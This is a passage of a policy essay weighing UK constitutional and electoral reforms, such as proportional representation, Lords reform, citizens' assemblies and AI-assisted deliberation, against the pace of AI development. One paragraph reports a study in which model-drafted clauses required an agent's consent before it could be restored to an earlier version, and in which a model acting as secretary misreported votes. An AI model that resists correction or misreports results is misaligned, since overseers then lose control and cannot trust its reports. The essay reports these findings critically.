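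Advice on the constitution is also weak at the top of government. In the Lords debate of July 2025, recorded by Parallel Parliament, a speaker for the Constitution Committee said that the minister for the constitution also dealt with EU relations and the infected blood inquiry. The committee wanted a senior minister whose advice a prime minister could not lightly ignore.

Green, in *A Burnham premiership looks promising for constitutional reform*, thinks fundamental change is unlikely before the next general election, due by August 2029. Even Unlock Democracy, which campaigns for a written constitution, asked the Lords committee for quicker measures, including a clear list of constitutional laws and duties in the Cabinet Manual. The group admits that the manual cannot enforce anything, but a written list would make breaches easier to spot and report. Officials could add to the manual now,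 for example by stating that ministers remain responsible for decisions an AI system makes on their department's behalf.

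## Reforming elections, the second chamber and public deliberation

Burnham wants to change how Britain chooses its lawmakers as well as the rules that bind them. On 29 September 2026 he announced a national commission on electoral reform, which Harrison (2026) welcomed in *It's happening* on behalf of the campaign group Make Votes Matter. He also wants to replace the House of Lords. Other reformers would seek advice from randomly chosen citizens, appoint someone to speak for future generations, or use AI to help write laws.

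### Proportional representation

Britain elects MPs by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins, even without a majority. Proportional representation (PR) systems give parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. Labour won its 2024 majority with 33.7% of the vote. Reform UK, according to the campaign group Open Britain, got only five seats for more than four million votes. If all 650 seats had matched vote shares, Labour would have had about 219 and the Liberal Democrats 79, together short of the 326 needed for a majority. People might vote differently under PR, but most cabinets would contain at least two parties, each able to block a bill.

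Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts that such governments change policy less often. He tested this in 1999 on major laws about working hours and conditions in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments passed fewer when their member parties were further apart politically. Coalitions also take time to form. After the Dutch election of March 2021, the parties took 299 days to install a government.

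In return, policies should last longer under proportional representation (PR), because a party entering government often has to share power with one that helped make the existing policy. Britain, without PR, nationalised its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. The evidence that PR makes policy more stable is encouraging but indirect. Irfan Nooruddin found in 2011 that economies tended to grow more steadily under coalitions, and attributed this to more predictable policy. Jared Finnegan found in 2022 that rich democracies with PR were more willing to accept costs now for climate benefits later. Neither studied technology policy, and countries with PR often differ from Britain in other ways, such as stronger unions and employers' associations.

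New Zealand is a closer comparison, because it inherited Britain's system and held its first election under PR in 1996. Its parliament can still act fast. In 2019 it banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. It can also still reverse itself. In December 2022 it passed a law to stop anyone born after 2008 from ever buying tobacco, and a new coalition repealed the law in February 2024, before the ban had begun. In December 2024 ministers introduced a bill to relax the rules on gene technology, but it had not passed a year later, partly because one of the governing parties objected.

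PR should therefore improve the state's decisions by giving them wider support, though an outdated rule might take longer to correct if a small party likes its effects. PR would do more to limit unchecked power. No British party has won half the vote since 1931, so under PR a prime minister would almost always need another party's consent to pass an Act.

Burnham intends to put electoral reform in Labour's next manifesto, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a National Commission on Electoral Reform?* When Platts (2026) wrote *How will the national commission on electoral reform work?* on 2 December, campaigners were still waiting to learn who would lead the commission. A group of MPs and peers has suggested that it start by asking what a suitable voting system should achieve (APPG for Fair Elections, *The PM's National Commission announcement, and what has happened since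 then*, 2026). Its criteria could include how well a government can make a policy and keep to it under a given voting system.

### The Lords, or an elected chamber

Horne (2026), who has worked as a lawyer for committees in both Houses, argues in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that the Lords examines bills better than the Commons, because MPs are overloaded with constituency work and many of the most knowledgeable peers would never stand for election. The Online Safety Act supports his view, since peers secured its requirement for "highly effective" age checks. This expertise helps the state to decide well and to correct drafting mistakes, but it does less to make ministers act. For example, peers passed a bill in 2024 to create an AI authority, but it died in the Commons.

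Prime ministers can appoint as many peers as they like, and they have used this power freely. Barber, in *Written Evidence RAP0006*, counts 29 peers created by Liz Truss, who held office for 49 days. Horne notes that members have a median age of 71 and no retirement age. Long experience is valuable on a subject like criminal procedure, but someone who left a laboratory 20 years ago may know little about frontier AI.

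A Lords committee has proposed retirement at 80 and a duty to attend at least 20% of sitting days, according to the House of Lords Library. Full Fact (2026) explains that members aged 85 would leave first and the limit would then fall. Under the attendance rule, a working surgeon or computer scientist who comes only for debates on their own subject might have to attend more often or leave. Horne would rather limit the prime minister's patronage and let the appointments commission block unsuitable candidates.

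Burnham finds it scandalous that half of the national legislature is unelected. He wants to shrink the Lords and then replace it with a senate representing the regions, according to Mahmood (2026) in *Andy Burnham says he won't hold back on early changes*. The Commission on Political Power sets out possible designs in its *Options Paper* but admits that there is little agreement on what a second chamber is for or who should sit in it.

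An elected senate would have a better claim to speak for voters, so it would probably use its powers more. Even the unelected Lords gained confidence when most hereditary peers left in 1999 and its membership became easier to defend. It defeated the Labour government more than 400 times in the next 11 years. Australia's Senate, which is elected by proportional representation, can block almost any bill, and in 1975 it held up the budget until the governor-general dismissed the prime minister. A British senate that kept only the Lords' power to delay could not block bills outright, but it could make a government with a bare Commons majority wait a year for an AI bill, or for a bill that removed AI decisions from the courts.

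### Kauders's People's Council

In *Reinventing democracy*, Kauders argues that electing the upper house without giving it more power would achieve nothing. He would replace the House of Lords and the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians through which ministers make some laws, with an elected People's Council. It would scrutinise government and investigate wrongdoing. He also proposes a federal parliament elected by proportional representation, and separate parliaments with equal powers for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

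The investigative role is the best part of the proposal, because it addresses the state's failure to notice problems. Kauders says the council would make scandals like Horizon far less likely. A council that could demand the Post Office's error logs in 2010 might have spared many victims years of waiting. But elected investigators may prefer cases that attract attention, and Horne complains that some Commons committee chairs already do. The council would also need technical staff able to read the logs. Without abolishing anything, Parliament could give an existing committee such staff and stronger powers to demand documents.

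Kauders would also replace royal assent with the people's assent to legislation. If every Act needed a popular vote, voters would face dozens of ballots a year. Switzerland has a more practical version, in which citizens can force a vote on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. In March 2021 Swiss voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue official digital identities. The government wrote a new version in which the state issues them, and voters narrowly approved it in September 2025. This took another four and a half years, but the new scheme had better privacy protection and clear public consent. Britain's recent digital identity scheme ended when the prime minister changed.

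The federal part of the plan would add more vetoes. Kauders wants the other nations to be able to override England's larger population in federal affairs. England has about 84% of the total, so representatives of the remaining 16% could stop a defence or security measure on AI that most voters wanted. That might hold the union together, as he intends, but it would not help the state act faster.

### Citizens' assemblies

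A citizens' assembly is a temporary body of people chosen by lot. Organisers usually write to thousands of random addresses and select from the people who reply, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. They have no party whip and no seat to defend, which should make it easier for them to settle questions that politicians are afraid to decide. An assembly is less useful for noticing a new technology, because somebody has to give it a question first.

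Ireland used a citizens' assembly to help settle its argument over abortion, which the constitution had banned in nearly all cases. From November 2016, 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the issue, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban, and abortion services began in January 2019. The assembly was only one cause of the change, because campaigners had been shifting public opinion for years, but it showed nervous politicians what informed citizens might decide.

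British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform did not change the law. In 2004 the Canadian province gave 160 citizens most of a year to study voting systems, and they chose a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. The government required 60% support in a referendum, but almost 58% voted in favour in May 2005, so the old system stayed. A second referendum in 2009 failed badly. Many voters knew little about the assembly's proposal.

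Politics Home's *Electoral reform needs citizens and MPs in the same room* (2026) proposes a different design for Burnham's commission, in which politicians would neither have sole control nor be left out. Ireland tried this from 2012 to 2014 with a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians. The convention recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. Politicians who have heard the evidence can defend the result in parliament, though they may also dominate the discussion with citizens.

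Assemblies on AI and genome editing have been small and had little visible effect. Twenty-one people with personal experience of genetic conditions met near Cambridge for four days in September 2022 to discuss editing human embryos. Most wanted the government to consider allowing it for serious conditions, but implanting an edited embryo is still a crime. The organisers chose people whom the law affects, so the vote is not a guide to wider public opinion. Belgium brought 60 randomly chosen citizens together for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss the EU's approach to AI, after negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act.

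A larger assembly is still cheap by government standards. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members and met over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member. Ministers had no duty to answer its recommendations. Parliament could improve on this by requiring a minister to accept or reject each recommendation within three months and give reasons.

### Speaking for future generations

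Governments may neglect a technology's long-term effects because the people who will live with them cannot vote yet. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. The government must produce a report on the future in each parliamentary term, and the committee's 17 MPs reply to it. They also commission their own studies, including a 2018 survey of 100 radical technologies. This work should help the state notice change early, but a 2020 study by Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who interviewed people involved with the committee, found that it had only modest influence on legislation. The committee seldom handles bills, so other committees can ignore it.

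Wales went further with the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. Public bodies must set long-term goals and explain how they are meeting them. A commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which they must respond to but can reject. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway near Newport that was expected to cost well over £1 billion. A planning inspector had backed the road, but the commissioner had opposed it as incompatible with the Act. Drakeford gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have cancelled it anyway. That year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, calling the Act "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

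Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written to advise charitable donors, is cautious about such reforms, concluding that the value of broad improvements to political institutions is very hard to establish. It counts the creation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the UK as recent successes, but such bodies do not necessarily change decisions. It favours research, and work in small, well-run countries whose policies others might copy, because mistakes there do less harm. It also warns that if one party adopted future generations as its cause, its opponents might turn against that cause.

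Wales is the kind of small country that Founders Pledge has in mind, but the Welsh Act has little bearing on frontier AI, which is largely Westminster's responsibility. A UK commissioner could be useful with a narrower job than the Welsh one, such as reporting on irreversible decisions before ministers make them. These would include decisions to release a gene-edited insect or to let companies publish the weights of very capable models.

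### Using AI to deliberate and draft

AI could speed up public discussion. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, reported in *Science* that they had tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a contested question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the draft with the widest predicted support, and the language model revised it.

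Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers also ran an online assembly with about 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. The results are useful, but 56% is a fairly small margin, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Group members wrote to the system without talking to one another. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. A department could reasonably use such a tool to find common ground among thousands of consultation responses, provided it published the originals and let people object to the summary.

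*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI a much larger role. In its scenario, a company's AI system obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before anyone can respond democratically. AI representatives might negotiate with that system in real time on the public's behalf. These representatives would work from a record of citizens' values, which an AI interviewer could build by asking people what they pay attention to when making a hard choice. Participants would then judge which values are wiser in particular situations. The paper cites an earlier trial of this method in which 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

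People can approve of a list of values without consenting to every decision that a machine derives from it. Edelman and colleagues leave open how such AI representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, raises a deeper objection in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), her review of a book by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. She argues that people form their preferences partly by taking part in politics, so a system that predicts their votes from past behaviour removes the process that might have changed their minds. A narrower version would avoid some of these problems. An AI representative could be allowed to pause a permit for a few days, until elected councillors met, but not to grant one.

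*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) tested whether AI can draft law for an unprecedented situation. The researchers had six families of language models write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. The sessions produced 627 clauses, many of them sensible adaptations of familiar rights.

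The drafts were weakest at specifying who makes decisions. Of 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, only 18 specified who could do it, and 27 required a fair process without naming a judge. Other clauses required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, but none addressed whether that consent would bind the restored agent. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, because its file came first alphabetically and it therefore always spoke first in the debate. The model acting as secretary also misreported some votes.

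Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the method can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them. They concede that their instructions may have left little room for courts and remedies. They also compared the drafts with existing law rather than with what human drafters would have written in the same exercise. Stronger models with better instructions might well name a judge every time, but that would not settle who takes the blame if the law turns out badly.

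In 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a local law on stolen water meters. He revealed this only after the council had passed it unanimously. The councillors still answer for the law because they voted for it, just as MPs answer for bills that government lawyers write. Accountability is harder to maintain when AI makes so many decisions that no human examines them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet point out in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that the legal rules on delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume a human official.

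Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions about benefits if an official is responsible for its operation. Parliament could apply the same rule to any AI system that exercises public power. But as the underpaid pensioners show, a responsible official is little help if nobody notices a mistake for decades. The official would also need to check a random sample of decisions and have the authority to switch the system off.

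### How long the reforms would take

The table compares the pace of the reforms with that of AI developers, assuming a new generation of models every four months. The dates for PR and the Lords run from December 2026 and assume that this parliament and the next both last as long as the law allows.

| Reform | Precedent or timetable | Months | Complete model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, up to its recommendations | Ireland, November 2016 to April 2017 | 5 | 1 |
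| Future generations law | Wales, from the bill's introduction in July 2014 to the start of its main duties in April 2016 | 21 | 5 |
| Citizens' assembly, up to a change in services | Ireland, November 2016 to January 2019 | 26 | 6 |
| Retirement age of 80 in the Lords | Fully in force in July 2034 | 91 | 22 |
| First general election under PR | Around August 2034 | 92 | 23 |
| Kauders's federal constitution | "Several parliaments", taken here as three of five years | 180 | 45 |

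The forecast for PR may be optimistic, because New Zealand took almost ten years to get from a royal commission's report to its first proportional election. It is even harder to predict when an elected second chamber will arrive. *Unfinished Business* (Garland, 2023) traces the promise of one to the opening words of the Parliament Act 1911. *Reform of the House of Lords* recounts that ministers introduced a bill in 2012 to elect most members, then abandoned it less than six weeks later. Starmer pledged an elected chamber in 2020, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill Debate* (2025), but his government settled for removing the last hereditary peers. Even that took 18 months, by the dates in Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026).

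A slow reform can still be worth making, since a new voting system might last for a century and affect technologies nobody has thought of yet. According to Founders Pledge, reformers should choose measures that work quickly if the gravest risks are close, but broad improvements to government make more sense if the risks are spread over a long period. PR and a new second chamber belong to the long-term case, so voters should judge them mainly on how they want to be governed.

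A citizens' assembly could help with AI much sooner. If ministers convened one in January 2027 on which risks an AI bill should cover, it could report by the summer, several months before Burnham hosts the G20. The AI Security Institute could brief the assembly's members, and an AI mediator could collect criticism of their draft report from thousands of other people. The assembly could not write the bill or make an American company obey it, but ministers would find it harder to keep postponing the choice.
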